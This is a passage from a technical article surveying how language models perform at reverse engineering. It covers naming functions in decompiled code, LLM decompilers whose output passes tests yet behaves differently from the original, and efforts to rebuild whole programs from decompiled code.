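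Without optimisation, 87.2% of eligible functions passed all eight checks. The share fell to 74.2%, then 68.7%, then 65.9% at `-O3`. At low optimisation, most failures came from functions in shared header files, because these functions can appear in several places and so have several candidates. At higher levels, the compiler inlines code and moves it around, which splits a function's address range into pieces that no longer line up.

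Many functions also disappear. REFORGE could evaluate 220 functions without optimisation but only 132 at `-O3`, which distorts simple comparisons between levels. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on each of two functions and 0.1 on each of two others, for an average of 0.3. If the compiler inlines the first two at `-O3`, the average falls to 0.1 even though the model's scores on the other two haven't changed. Optimisation then appears to have made naming harder, when the average has changed only because it covers different functions. This effect is called *survivorship bias*.

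The remedy is to compare each function with itself across optimisation levels. Koller and Schmidt match functions by where they are declared in the source code, because identifiers taken from the binary change for about 86% of functions between the two lowest levels. The paired comparison gave no convincing evidence that optimisation hurts naming, although the unpaired averages had suggested that it does. From no optimisation to `-O3`, the change in mean token F1 ranged from −0.006 to +0.033, depending on the model.

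The surviving functions were structurally simpler than the ones that vanished, which is puzzling because simpler functions might be expected to raise the average. Perhaps they contain fewer clues. The paired result applies only to functions that still exist at `-O3`. An analyst must also understand the functions that were inlined, and the test doesn't measure how much harder that is.

### What the seven models scored

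Koller and Schmidt gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 the pseudocode of each function, its call relationships and a summary of its control flow. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 Coder and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model proposed three names per function, in order of preference.

First choices had a mean token F1 of only about 0.18 to 0.29, and more than half the guesses shared no word with the original name. Between 1.9% and 7.1% matched exactly. An exact match is a strict test, because two developers independently choose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time, according to a study that *REBENCH* cites.

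Synonyms explain a small part of the low scores. Koller and Schmidt re-scored all the guesses with embeddings, using random pairs of names as a baseline. Among guesses that shared no word with the original name, 19.3% were closer to it than the names in 95% of random pairs were to each other, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Subtracting that 5% leaves roughly one in seven of these guesses as reasonable names, or about 8% of all guesses. The rest were on average no closer than random names. The embedding model is a rough measure of similarity, since it rated a true pair above a random pair only 78% of the time.

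The models largely had trouble with the same functions. Koller and Schmidt take this as a sign that the pseudocode limits the scores more than the model does. A typical function contained just two meaningful words, not counting Ghidra's automatic labels. If they are right, a stronger model would do little better with the same input, though an agent could look for evidence elsewhere in the binary. The study tested no model released in 2026, so its scores can't show whether this is true. The test programs were also small and synthetic, so the results are weak evidence about real software.

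Having a model suggest three names for each function helps somewhat. The best of the three was better than the first choice for 14% to 27% of functions, depending on the model. But it is hard to pick the best one. The models always gave their first choice the highest confidence score, and picking the name that best matched words in the pseudocode made the results slightly worse.

### REBENCH: more code, smaller models

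*REBENCH* (April 2026) is a large benchmark built from 96 open-source projects, which Won, Jin and colleagues compiled for four types of processor at four optimisation levels. They decompiled each program with and without debugging information, and used positions in memory to link each variable in the stripped version to its real name and type. They then replaced the names and types with placeholders such as `FUNC1`, `VAR1` and `TYPE1` for the model to fill in.

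They tested seven open models with 13 to 15 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025, after fine-tuning each on the task. The table gives the best F1 score among the seven.

| Task and optimisation | 64-bit Intel | 32-bit Intel | ARM | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names, none | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Function names, `-O3` | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Variable names, none | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
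| Variable names, `-O3` | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Types, none | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Types, `-O3` | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Types were hardest, partly because the scoring requires an exact match, down to whether an integer is signed. Function names were no harder at `-O3`, which is consistent with REFORGE. When the models read disassembly instead of pseudocode, their scores for function names generally rose with optimisation. On 64-bit Intel code, Phi-4's score rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Won and colleagues suggest that optimised instructions are more regular and so easier to interpret. But this comparison is unpaired, so a change in which functions remained could also explain the rise.

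These scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The tested models were small and read at most 1,024 tokens of input. The placeholders can also hide more than stripping does. In the paper's worked example, even `printf` and `scanf` become `FUNC2` and `FUNC3`. But some scores may be too high. Won and colleagues chose training functions at random instead of separating training and test data by project, and they acknowledge that their filter can miss copies of a function that optimisation has changed. Leakage between the two sets might help explain the oddly high scores for function names on 32-bit Intel, though they don't examine this.

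### ReCopilot: training a model for the task

In contrast to REBENCH's use of placeholders, ReCopilot gives the model as much context as it can use. Chen and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Coder, a general coding model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on pseudocode paired with its source code, then on worked examples of reasoning about binaries.

When an analyst asks about a function, the tool also collects its callers and callees. By default it keeps the ten most informative, according to this score:

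*S* = *N* + min(1, 25*t* / *l*) + *c*

*N* is 1 if the function has a name and 0 otherwise, *t* is the number of strings, *l* is the number of lines, and *c* is the fraction of the functions it calls that have names. The stripped `withdraw` function has no name, contains one string in about ten lines, and calls only `puts`, which still has its name. It scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 out of 3. ReCopilot also traces each variable through the surrounding functions and marks where the same value reappears, because models easily lose track of a value as it passes from one function to another.

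The test set contained 1,038 functions from 16 projects. The naming score is roughly the percentage of the original names' words that the model recovered, so it isn't comparable with the F1 scores above. All four models in the table received the same context.

| Model | Function names | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ReCopilot (7 billion parameters) | 50.6 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 40.2 | 56.9 |
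| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct (7 billion parameters) | 34.6 | 50.5 |

Training added 16 points over a standard model of the same size and family. But DeepSeek-R1 reached 46.6 with a different prompt, which narrows ReCopilot's lead to four points. Removing the variable tracing lowered DeepSeek-V3's naming score from 40.2 to 35.1, but slightly improved its summaries. Chen and colleagues didn't test the callers and callees separately, so their contribution is unknown.

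Much stronger general models have appeared since August 2025, so ReCopilot may no longer lead in naming. Its small size is still useful to analysts who can't send a file to an outside service.

The summary scores need more caution than the naming scores. A language model judged each summary with four yes-or-no questions, on coverage, accuracy, readability and whether it was misleading. A readable summary with good coverage could therefore get half marks even if it was inaccurate and misleading. Model judges also sometimes disagree with people about names. *DecompileBench* (2025) measured agreement between a model judge and human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.53 on whether names were meaningless and 0.66 on whether they were incorrect. The model tended to object to small differences in wording, while people objected only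 to names that would mislead a reader.

### Whether a good name shows understanding

An agent could describe everything a function called `withdraw` does and still score zero for naming it `debit`. Another could get full marks by guessing the name from the string "insufficient funds" alone, even if a bug made the function add the amount to the balance instead of subtracting it.

Experiments on source code suggest that models can recognise behaviour without names. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) replaced the names in programs with random ones and asked models to identify the algorithms. The share of algorithms identified fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points. Well-known algorithms are a favourable case, though, because their structure is familiar. The instructions of `withdraw`, by contrast, don't show whether it updates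 a bank balance or the stock in a warehouse.

Misleading names are more harmful than missing ones. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in functions with names from unrelated code, leaving behaviour unchanged. The models' summaries often shifted towards what the borrowed names suggested, and neither different prompts nor fine-tuning removed the problem. The larger models in the study were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all much less capable than today's models, so the effect may be weaker now.

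People make the same mistake. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues gave 40 people with reverse-engineering experience four decompiled functions, some with variable and type names suggested by a tool called DIRTY. The suggestions made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly, even though *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) had reported that DIRTY recovers 66.4% of original variable names.

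For one function, which visits every node of a tree, DIRTY chose sensible names but swapped two of the arguments' names. The code calls one argument as a function, but DIRTY labelled it as data and labelled the data argument as a function. Almost everyone who saw the plain pseudocode matched the arguments correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's names got them wrong. The people who answered correctly had checked how the code used each argument.

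Yang and colleagues also found that names more similar to the originals weren't reliably associated with better answers. The study used only four functions, so this is weak evidence about similarity scores in general. The tree example is stronger evidence because it shows directly how people misread the code.

### Wrong names in the database

In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (Archibald and Thijssen, 2026), an agent saved its guesses in Ghidra's database as it worked. It sometimes renamed a function based on a single cross-reference. In programs with hundreds of functions, it genuinely analysed only 10% to 15% of them. When it later examined the callers of functions it had already processed, it also got those functions' signatures wrong, so names and types became inconsistent across the binary.

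Archibald and Thijssen describe these failures but do not count how many later errors each bad name caused. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed programs, which suggests that a wrong name can persist once it is in the code.

A saved guess can also affect what a model reads next. ReCopilot's formula, as published, gives a function one point for having a name, correct or not. If an agent wrongly renames `withdraw` as `log_error`, the function's score rises from 2 to 3, and the function becomes more likely to appear as context when the model analyses its callers.

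## Decompiled functions that pass their tests and behave differently: Decompile-Diverge

A wrong function name doesn't change the pseudocode, so an analyst who doubts the name can still check what the code does. LLM decompilers rewrite the code itself, so if one changes a comparison or a constant, the change looks like part of the original program. The rewritten code may still compile and pass its tests.

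### Refining pseudocode or translating assembly

There are two kinds of LLM decompiler. *Refinement models* rewrite the pseudocode from a conventional decompiler such as Ghidra, while *end-to-end models* translate disassembly directly into C. In *LLM4Decompile*, Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024) built both kinds from the same general coding models. Their best end-to-end model produced code that passed the tests for 45.4% of the functions in HumanEval-Decompile, a set of 164 short programming exercises, but for only 18.0% in ExeBench, whose functions come from real projects. Refining Ghidra's output improved the pass rate by a further 16.2%, probably because Ghidra has already recovered most of the logic.

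Other refinement systems differ mainly in how much they change. SK2Decompile uses one model to recover the structure of the code, with placeholders for all the names, and a second to fill them in. Dramko and colleagues point out that LLM4Decompile, unlike Idioms, refers to structs without defining them, so a reader can't tell which bytes a field access touches.

*DeGPT* (Hu, Liang and Chen, 2024) takes the most cautious approach. A general-purpose model simplifies the pseudocode, renames variables and adds comments in separate steps. After each step, a program checks whether the edit changes how the code computes its values, and rejects it if so. Harmful changes made up 21.9% of the model's simplification responses, and the check caught 85% of those changes.

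Among the end-to-end systems, *SLaDe* combines a small model of about 200 million parameters with conventional type inference. Nova (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also learns to match assembly with the source code of the same function, according to *ASAP* (2026).

### What the training rewards

LLM4Decompile learns to reproduce the original source one token at a time. If *x* is the input and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the source, training minimises

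*L* = −[log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + log *P*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) + …]

Each term penalizes the model for giving the correct next token a low probability, regardless of what the code does. In the payment program, changing `acc->balance < amount` to `acc->balance <= amount` makes `withdraw` refuse a payment equal to the whole balance. This one-token error can receive about the same penalty as naming a variable `amt` instead of `amount`.

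*SK2Decompile* adds reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole functions and receives a score for each. The score for structure is

*r* = 0 if the code does not compile, and 1 + *J* if it does

Here *J* is the number of placeholders that appear in both the generated code and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either. A version of `withdraw` that added the payment to the balance would compile and use the same placeholders, so it would get the maximum score of 2. A separate score rewards names similar in meaning to the originals. The paper rejects scoring code by running tests because building tests and working environments for real programs often takes too many resources.

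*AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does include tests in its main score, which is −1 for code that doesn't compile, −0.6 for a crash or timeout, −0.3 for wrong outputs and 1 for passing every test. This rewards correct behaviour only on the inputs in the tests.

### A wrong answer that passes ten tests

The ExeBench function `decode6` shows how little a few tests may cover. It converts a grid cell's number into a column *x* and a row *y*. The cells are grouped into vertical bands, each six columns wide except the last, which takes the remaining columns. The original keeps the standard width of 6 separate from the width of the current band. SK2Decompile's version stores both in one variable, which starts at 6 and changes when the function reaches the last band.

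For cell 100 in a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the calculation goes as follows, with all divisions rounded down.

| Step | Original | SK2Decompile's version |
|---|---|---|
| Bands before the last one | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 | 2 |
| Band containing cell 100 | 100 / (8 × 6) = 2, the last band | 2, the last band |
| Width of the last band | 16 − 2 × 6 = 4 | 4, which overwrites the 6 |
| Cells in the earlier bands | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
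| Position within the last band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| *x* | 2 × 6 + remainder of 4 / 4 = 12 | 2 × 4 + remainder of 36 / 4 = 8 |
| *y* | 7 − 4 / 4 = 6 | 7 − 36 / 4 = −2 |

The original returns (12, 6). SK2Decompile's version returns (8, −2), and there is no row −2. It returns a negative row number for all 32 cells of the last band, which is a quarter of the grid. A program that used these coordinates to write into an image would write outside it.

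ExeBench supplies ten tests for `decode6`, and none of them reaches the last band. SK2Decompile's version therefore passes all ten.

LLM4Decompile's version also passes, but has a different fault. The original divides the cell number by the band size to check whether the cell is in the last band. LLM4Decompile's version instead multiplies to get the total size of the earlier bands, then compares the cell number with that total. The two checks are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but a 64-bit product can overflow. In a grid 10 billion columns wide and 1 billion rows high, the product for cell 0 is about 10¹⁹. This is too large for a signed 64-bit number and wraps around to a negative one, so the function places cell 0 in the last band. No real image is this large, so the fault may never matter unless an attacker can choose the dimensions.

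Liu and colleagues ran both versions on 100 generated inputs. SK2Decompile's version gave the right answer on 70 and LLM4Decompile's on 66. The pseudocode from Ghidra and Hex-Rays was right on all 100.

### How Decompile-Diverge compares two functions

Liu and colleagues published Decompile-Diverge in September 2026 to automatically find decompiled functions that pass their tests but behave differently from the original. Because it needs the original source code, it can be used to evaluate decompilers but not to analyse unknown binaries.

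It first generates a *driver*, a small program that reads bytes from a file, turns them into arguments and calls the function. For `decode6`, the driver would read three integers and set aside memory for the two results. The fuzzer AFL++ then runs the original function through the driver, changing the inputs and keeping those that reach new code. Fuzzing lasts up to five minutes for functions from existing benchmarks and up to ten minutes for the others. All the inputs are generated before any decompiled code is tested, and every system is tested on the same ones.

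Decompile-Diverge next replaces the original function with the decompiled one, without correcting it, and runs it on the saved inputs. It detects crashes using a build with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that stops a program when it accesses memory incorrectly. It uses a second, ordinary build to compare the state that the original and decompiled functions leave behind: the return value, the data the function wrote and the program's global variables. The comparison excludes the stack, the heap (memory that a program requests while running) and the processor's registers, because recompiling can change their layout without changing behaviour.

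Each function that compiles gets one of three labels:

- **Matched**: it agrees with the original on every input.
- **Divergence**: it differs on at least one input, for example by returning another value, crashing or never finishing.
- **Crash Absence**: an input that crashes a vulnerable original no longer crashes the decompiled version. Only the tests on known vulnerabilities use this label, and it takes precedence over Divergence.

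The share of Matched functions is an upper bound on the share that behave like the original. A function may differ on an input that the fuzzer never generated, or in memory that the comparison leaves out. With only the ten ExeBench tests, for example, both faulty versions of `decode6` would have counted as Matched. The shares for Divergence and Crash Absence are lower bounds, because each counted case is an observed difference and others may have gone undetected.

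These bounds are calculated as if every generated input were legitimate. A fuzzer can generate unreasonable image sizes that no caller would ever pass, so some of the divergences may be impossible in the complete program.

### Passing every test and still diverging

Liu and colleagues tested eight systems. One was GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model from 2026 with no special training in decompilation. They used it both to refine pseudocode and to translate assembly. They ran DeGPT with Qwen3.6 in place of the outdated GPT-3.5, so the DeGPT results apply to its procedure rather than to the published system.

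The table gives results for HumanEval and ExeBench. The "diverged anyway" columns show what percentage of the functions that passed all their supplied tests still behaved differently from the original on the fuzzed inputs.

| System | HumanEval: passed (%) | Diverged anyway (%) | ExeBench: passed (%) | Diverged anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 81 | 2 | 58 | 1 |
| Hex-Rays | 86 | 1 | 75 | 5 |
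| LLM4Decompile, refining Ghidra | 85 | 7 | 61 | 8 |
| DeGPT with Qwen3.6, refining Ghidra | 81 | 1 | 59 | 2 |
| SK2Decompile, refining Hex-Rays | 50 | 4 | 69 | 6 |
| Idioms, refining Hex-Rays | 1 | – | 6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 61 | 1 | 67 | 6 |
| Nova, end-to-end | 34 | 13 | 31 | 10 |
| SLaDe, end-to-end | 51 | 4 | 42 | 3 |
| AutoDecompiler, end-to-end | 1 | too few | 5 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2, end-to-end | 72 | 5 | 64 | 5 |

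Across all systems and the three benchmarks that come with tests, 4.9% of the 12,133 decompiled versions that passed their tests still behaved differently from the original. The highest rate for a single system was Nova's 13% on HumanEval. In 77% of all the divergent cases, the function returned or stored something different without crashing, so nothing would alert a user.

Conventional decompilers have this problem too. On ExeBench, Hex-Rays's rate is 5%, close to the 6% of SK2Decompile and GLM-5.2, which refine its output. But these rates, like the 4.9% average, leave out functions that also failed a supplied test. With those included, LLM4Decompile diverged on 21% of ExeBench functions and SK2Decompile on 17%, compared with 4% for Ghidra and 3% for Hex-Rays.

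The fuzzed inputs also miss errors. Of the 15,379 versions that Liu and colleagues could score with both the supplied tests and the fuzzed inputs, 1.2% failed a supplied test but counted as Matched, so the upper bound is a limitation in practice.

Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, found a similar rate using *symbolic execution*, which treats the inputs as unknowns and works out the conditions under which a program takes each path. A solver then looks for an input on which the original and the decompiled version give different results, and running both confirms the difference. Of the decompiled versions that passed all ten of their tests, 4.5% differed from the original. The study used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a different selection of functions, so the closeness to 4.9% is partly a coincidence. Fuzzing the same versions for two minutes exposed differences in only 2.4%.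 Decompile-Diverge fuzzes for longer, but it probably misses some of the same kinds of difference.

### More code that compiles, less that behaves correctly

Benchmark functions are mostly short and use simple types, so Liu and colleagues also collected 300 functions from GitHub libraries, 291 of which they could test, and 287 functions with vulnerabilities listed in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The percentages below are of all functions in each set, including those whose decompiled code didn't compile.

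| System | GitHub: built | Matched | Divergence | CVE: built | Matched | Divergence | Crash Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75 | 74 | 1 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| LLM4Decompile, refining Ghidra | 90 | 62 | 28 | 64 | 38 | 17 | 9 |
| DeGPT with Qwen3.6, refining Ghidra | 74 | 69 | 5 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Hex-Rays | 81 | 78 | 3 | 23 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| SK2Decompile, refining Hex-Rays | 41 | 32 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
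| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 80 | 71 | 9 | 31 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| Idioms, refining Hex-Rays | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nova, end-to-end | 11 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, end-to-end | 41 | 28 | 13 | 23 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| AutoDecompiler, end-to-end | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SLaDe, end-to-end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

LLM4Decompile had the highest build rate. On the GitHub functions, it raised Ghidra's build rate from 75% to 90% but lowered the share of Matched functions from 74% to 62%. It would therefore rank above Ghidra if a benchmark measured only recompilability, but below it if the benchmark measured behaviour.

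LLM4Decompile's refined version matched the original on 42 functions where Ghidra's didn't, but failed to match it on 77 where Ghidra's did. Both matched on 137 functions and neither did on 35. Most of LLM4Decompile's divergences, 23 of the 28 percentage points, were changed results rather than new crashes.

GLM-5.2 did much better as a refiner, with 80% of the GitHub functions building and 71% matching. Those rates are close to those of the Hex-Rays pseudocode it started from, so a more capable model may avoid much of the damage. But GLM-5.2 didn't improve on that pseudocode by either measure.

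### Vulnerabilities that disappear

LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183 of the 287 CVE functions. In 25 of those 183 (14%, or 8.7% of all 287), an input that crashed the original did not crash the decompiled version. The crash also disappeared in 11 of the 66 functions that GLM-5.2 successfully translated from assembly. No crashes disappeared in Ghidra's own pseudocode, and three did in Hex-Rays's.

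This could happen with the payment program, whose `account` struct has room for a 16-byte name. Suppose another function copies a customer's name into that field without checking its length, so a 20-byte name overwrites whatever comes next in memory. A model trained on a lot of careful C code might add a check that rejects long names, or declare the field as 32 bytes so that the 20-byte name fits. Either version would look sensible, but the flaw would still be in the binary.

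Liu and colleagues found that vulnerabilities disappeared when they depended on a type width, constant or *guard* (a check that stops the function from continuing) that the model had changed or added. The lack of a crash doesn't prove that the whole flaw is gone, since a different input might still trigger it. But anyone who tests the rewritten code with the known input will wrongly conclude that the function is safe.

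Liu and colleagues checked whether the errors came from the models or the conventional decompilers by adding the declarations the decompilers' pseudocode needed to compile and running it on the same inputs. The refinement systems had 114 cases of Divergence or Crash Absence on the CVE functions. In 71 of them, the pseudocode behaved like the original function, so the model had introduced the error. In 27, the pseudocode was already wrong, and in 16 it still didn't compile.

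### From visible gaps to invented code

When Ghidra's pseudocode failed to compile, the error named one of Ghidra's placeholders in 43% of cases. In 42% to 72% of the compilation failures from the specialised systems other than DeGPT, the error instead named something that appeared in neither the input nor the original source.

An expression such as `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` reads four bytes at position 40 of some block of memory. To turn it into ordinary C, a model has to give the block a type and the field a name, neither of which is in the binary. If the invented field doesn't exist in the surrounding code, the function won't compile. If the function compiles but the field refers to the wrong bytes or has the wrong width, the function may behave differently from the original.

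Liu and colleagues counted the placeholders and other decompiler notation that each refinement system removed. The table's last column gives the share of each system's compiled GitHub functions that diverged.

| System | Decompiler notation removed | Introduced fields / types / called functions | Diverged after compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGPT with Qwen3.6 | 16% | 0 / 0 / 20 | 7% |
| GLM-5.2, refining | 40% | 75 / 134 / 202 | 10% |
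| SK2Decompile | 98% | 843 / 773 / 170 | 20% |
| LLM4Decompile | 98% | 255 / 362 / 37 | 31% |

The systems that removed more notation diverged more often. SK2Decompile introduced more notation than LLM4Decompile but diverged less often, perhaps because so much of what it invented stopped the code from compiling. LLM4Decompile tends to make small changes that still compile, such as a different integer type or constant.

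The pattern also holds within systems. On GitHub, 53% of the compiled functions that contained an invented field, type or called function diverged, compared with 20% of those that didn't. The gap remained when Liu and colleagues compared functions of similar length. Difficult functions may still lead to both more inventions and more errors, so this doesn't prove that the inventions cause the divergence.

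Some of the changes counted as "invented" are fairly harmless. When Liu and colleagues inspected 60 of the flagged outputs by hand, only 12% of the introduced names had no counterpart in the program. The rest were new names or replacements for real things, most often a standard library function called in place of the project's own macro or wrapper. The replacement may behave identically, or it may skip a check that the wrapper performs.

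The counts don't include guards, constants or errors in the logic. SK2Decompile's version of `decode6` has an error in the logic. Its only mistake is to merge two variables, and it introduces no field, type or function, so an analyst who looked only for suspicious names would find nothing wrong with it.

### How much weight the rankings can bear

Comparisons between a refinement system and the pseudocode it started from are more reliable than the rankings. In Decompile-Diverge, AutoDecompiler passed the tests on 1% of HumanEval functions, whereas Liu, Sun and colleagues reported 79% for their 6.7-billion-parameter end-to-end model. Their evaluation let the model revise its answer after seeing compiler errors and failed tests, which may explain part of the difference. Idioms reads pseudocode in which called functions have only numbered labels, and part of its job is to name them. Decompile-Diverge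 inserts Idioms' code unchanged, so code that calls a function by a new name won't compile. The 2% build rate is therefore a poor measure of whether Idioms understood the function.

The choice of functions may also make the results look too good. The automatic drivers can't handle function pointers, multidimensional arrays or many project-specific structs, although Liu and colleagues wrote seven drivers by hand. The GitHub functions have a median length of only 23 lines. Longer functions with more complicated data give a model more chances to make mistakes and are harder to cover with fuzzing. Even on the CVE functions, the inputs reached only 74% of branches on average.

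Decompile-Diverge tested none of the leading models of late 2026. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, which passed the tests for 60% of HumanEval functions when translating assembly. DeepSeek-V4, working as a coding agent, passed 94% when refining pseudocode. These scores are much higher than LLM4Decompile's in 2024, but they come from fixed tests and don't show how many of the passing functions would diverge from the originals on other inputs. Stronger models probably make fewer mistakes, but it is not known whether their remaining mistakes are easier to notice.

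### Auditing the clean version

A model's decompiled code can contain a security flaw that the binary doesn't have. In an example from Hu, Wang and Leach, the original function rejects any request that extends past the end of a buffer. The decompiled version adds the request's starting position to its length and compares the sum with the buffer's size. If the position is 16 and the length is 4,294,967,280, the 32-bit sum wraps around to 0, and the function accepts a request far larger than the buffer. An auditor who reported this flaw would be reporting a bug that the model introduced. The mistake is easy to catch by running the same input on the original binary, which rejects it.

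A flaw that is in the binary but missing from the decompiled code is harder to catch. If a fuzzer finds no crash in the decompiled code, there is no input to try on the binary, and an auditor may see a length check that the binary lacks and move on to the next function. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of people working with language models, found that hallucinations sometimes made experts worse at identifying vulnerabilities.

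Refining still has practical value, since LLM4Decompile produced correct, compilable code for 38% of the vulnerable functions and Ghidra did so for 27%. But an auditor without the source can't tell which functions are correct. Of the vulnerable functions that compiled, only 60% of LLM4Decompile's matched the original, compared with about 90% of those from Ghidra's pseudocode.

An auditor can use the clean version to find interesting code quickly, then check any conclusion against the pseudocode or the instructions. Guards deserve the most attention, since an invented one can hide a flaw completely. A real length check must appear in the disassembly as a comparison and a conditional jump, or as equivalent instructions. It is safer to fuzz the original binary than the rewritten code. If that is impractical, an auditor can fuzz the rewritten code and replay the inputs on both versions, including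 those that cause no crash. For `decode6`, replaying a single input from the last band would expose the error.

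## Rebuilding whole programs from decompiled code: CodeFuse-DeBench

A company that has lost a program's source code may want to fix a bug in the program or move it to a different processor. For either job, the decompiled functions have to build together into a complete program that does what the original did.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each decompiled function is correct with probability *p*, and errors in different functions are independent of each other. A program with *n* functions is then entirely correct with probability

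*P* = *p*ⁿ

| Chance that each function is correct | 30 functions | 100 functions | 2,300 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 74% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 10% |

The first row is close to what Decompile-Diverge found for functions that had passed their tests. The last column represents a program about the size of LibXML2. Each function in a program that large would need about a 99.97% chance of being correct for the whole program to have a 50% chance of being entirely right.

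Independence is a rough assumption. One wrong struct can break every function that uses it, so errors tend to cluster, and a program may never call a faulty function. But tests of single functions miss mismatches between functions. Suppose a model decompiles `withdraw` and `deposit` separately, and puts the balance at position 4 in `withdraw` but position 0 in `deposit`. Each function passes tests that use its own version of the struct. In the rebuilt program, a deposit changes the customer's ID number, and the next withdrawal uses a balance that doesn't include the deposit.

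### How DeBench rebuilds a program

In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often whole programs can be rebuilt from decompiled code. They wrote 240 small test functions and grouped them into eight source files by topic, such as control flow, memory and C++ objects. They compiled each file with two compilers, at five optimisation settings, for four types of processor, and both with and without debugging information, which gave 640 binaries. Each binary includes code that calls the test functions and prints their results.

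Five conventional decompilers (IDA, Ghidra, RetDec, Angr and BinaryAI) processed the binaries. A language model then tried to make the output compile. In each of up to 50 rounds, it received the compiler's error messages and edited the code. It could also write stubs, minimal stand-ins for missing functions. The repair models were GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-Plus and MiniMax-M2.5. Few programs that still failed after 30 rounds succeeded later, because the model had usually got stuck or kept reintroducing errors it had already fixed.

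A build can fail in two places. The compiler may reject the code, or the *linker*, which joins the compiled pieces and fills in their addresses, may be unable to find something the code refers to. If the build succeeds, DeBench runs the original and rebuilt programs and compares what they print:

- **Exact**: every result matches, in the same order.
- **Partial**: some results match and others don't.
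- **Fail**: the results contradict the original's, or the program crashes before printing any that can be compared.
- **Unsupported**: there is no printed evidence to compare.

"Partial" is a low bar. A file contains 30 test functions on average, and one matching result is enough.

### Most rebuilt programs reproduce nothing

The best combination, IDA with Qwen3.5-Plus, rebuilt 470 of the 640 binaries (73.4%, although the paper's text gives 73.8%). The paper also reports that 22.3% reproduced at least some of the original's behaviour and 1.2% matched its output exactly.

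These percentages have different bases. The text describes the 22.3% as a share of the rebuilt programs, but the detailed results imply that it is a share of all 640. For example, IDA's reported 20.6% with GLM-4.7 is 132 out of 640. As a share of the programs that IDA and Qwen3.5-Plus rebuilt, the 22.3% would be about 30%. The 1.2% is the share of exact matches among all the programs rebuilt with GLM-4.7 across the five decompilers, not a result for this pair.

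The table gives the GLM-4.7 results on a common basis.

| Decompiler | Rebuilt, out of 640 | Exact or partial | As a share of all 640 | As a share of those rebuilt | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | 445 | 132 | 20.6% | 29.7% | 15 |
| Ghidra | 470 | 107 | 16.7% | 22.8% | 5 |
| BinaryAI | 385 | 57 | 8.9% | 14.8% | 1 |
| Angr | 306 | 28 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 3 |
| RetDec | 339 | 5 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0 |

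Errors in IDA's rebuilt programs are far from independent. Its 15 exact matches are 3.4% of those programs. If errors were independent and each program had 30 functions, that rate would mean each function was correct about 89% of the time, and nearly every program would get at least one result right. About 70% got none. A single crash near the start, for example, can prevent correct functions from producing results.

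Comparisons of individual function calls can hide this. With GLM-4.7, 78.5% of the calls compared had the same inputs and outputs in both versions. Angr had the highest rate, 91.3%, although fewer than one in ten of its rebuilt programs reproduced anything. The comparison covers only calls that happened in both runs, so it leaves out everything a program failed to reach.

Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that better decompilers would help more than better repair models. With Qwen3.5-Plus as the repair model, switching the decompiler from RetDec to IDA raised the share of binaries that reproduced some behaviour about 20-fold, from 1.1% to 22.3%. With IDA, switching the repair model from MiniMax-M2.5 to Qwen3.5-Plus raised it 1.6-fold, from 13.9% to 22.3%.

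The 20-fold figure depends heavily on RetDec, whose output was often too long for the models to read. With GLM-4.7, the difference between IDA and Ghidra is only about 1.2-fold, less than the effect of changing the model. Changing the model mainly affected whether programs built. If the 13.9% is also a share of all 640, about 27% of the programs that MiniMax-M2.5 rebuilt from IDA's output reproduced some of the original behaviour, close to the 30% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

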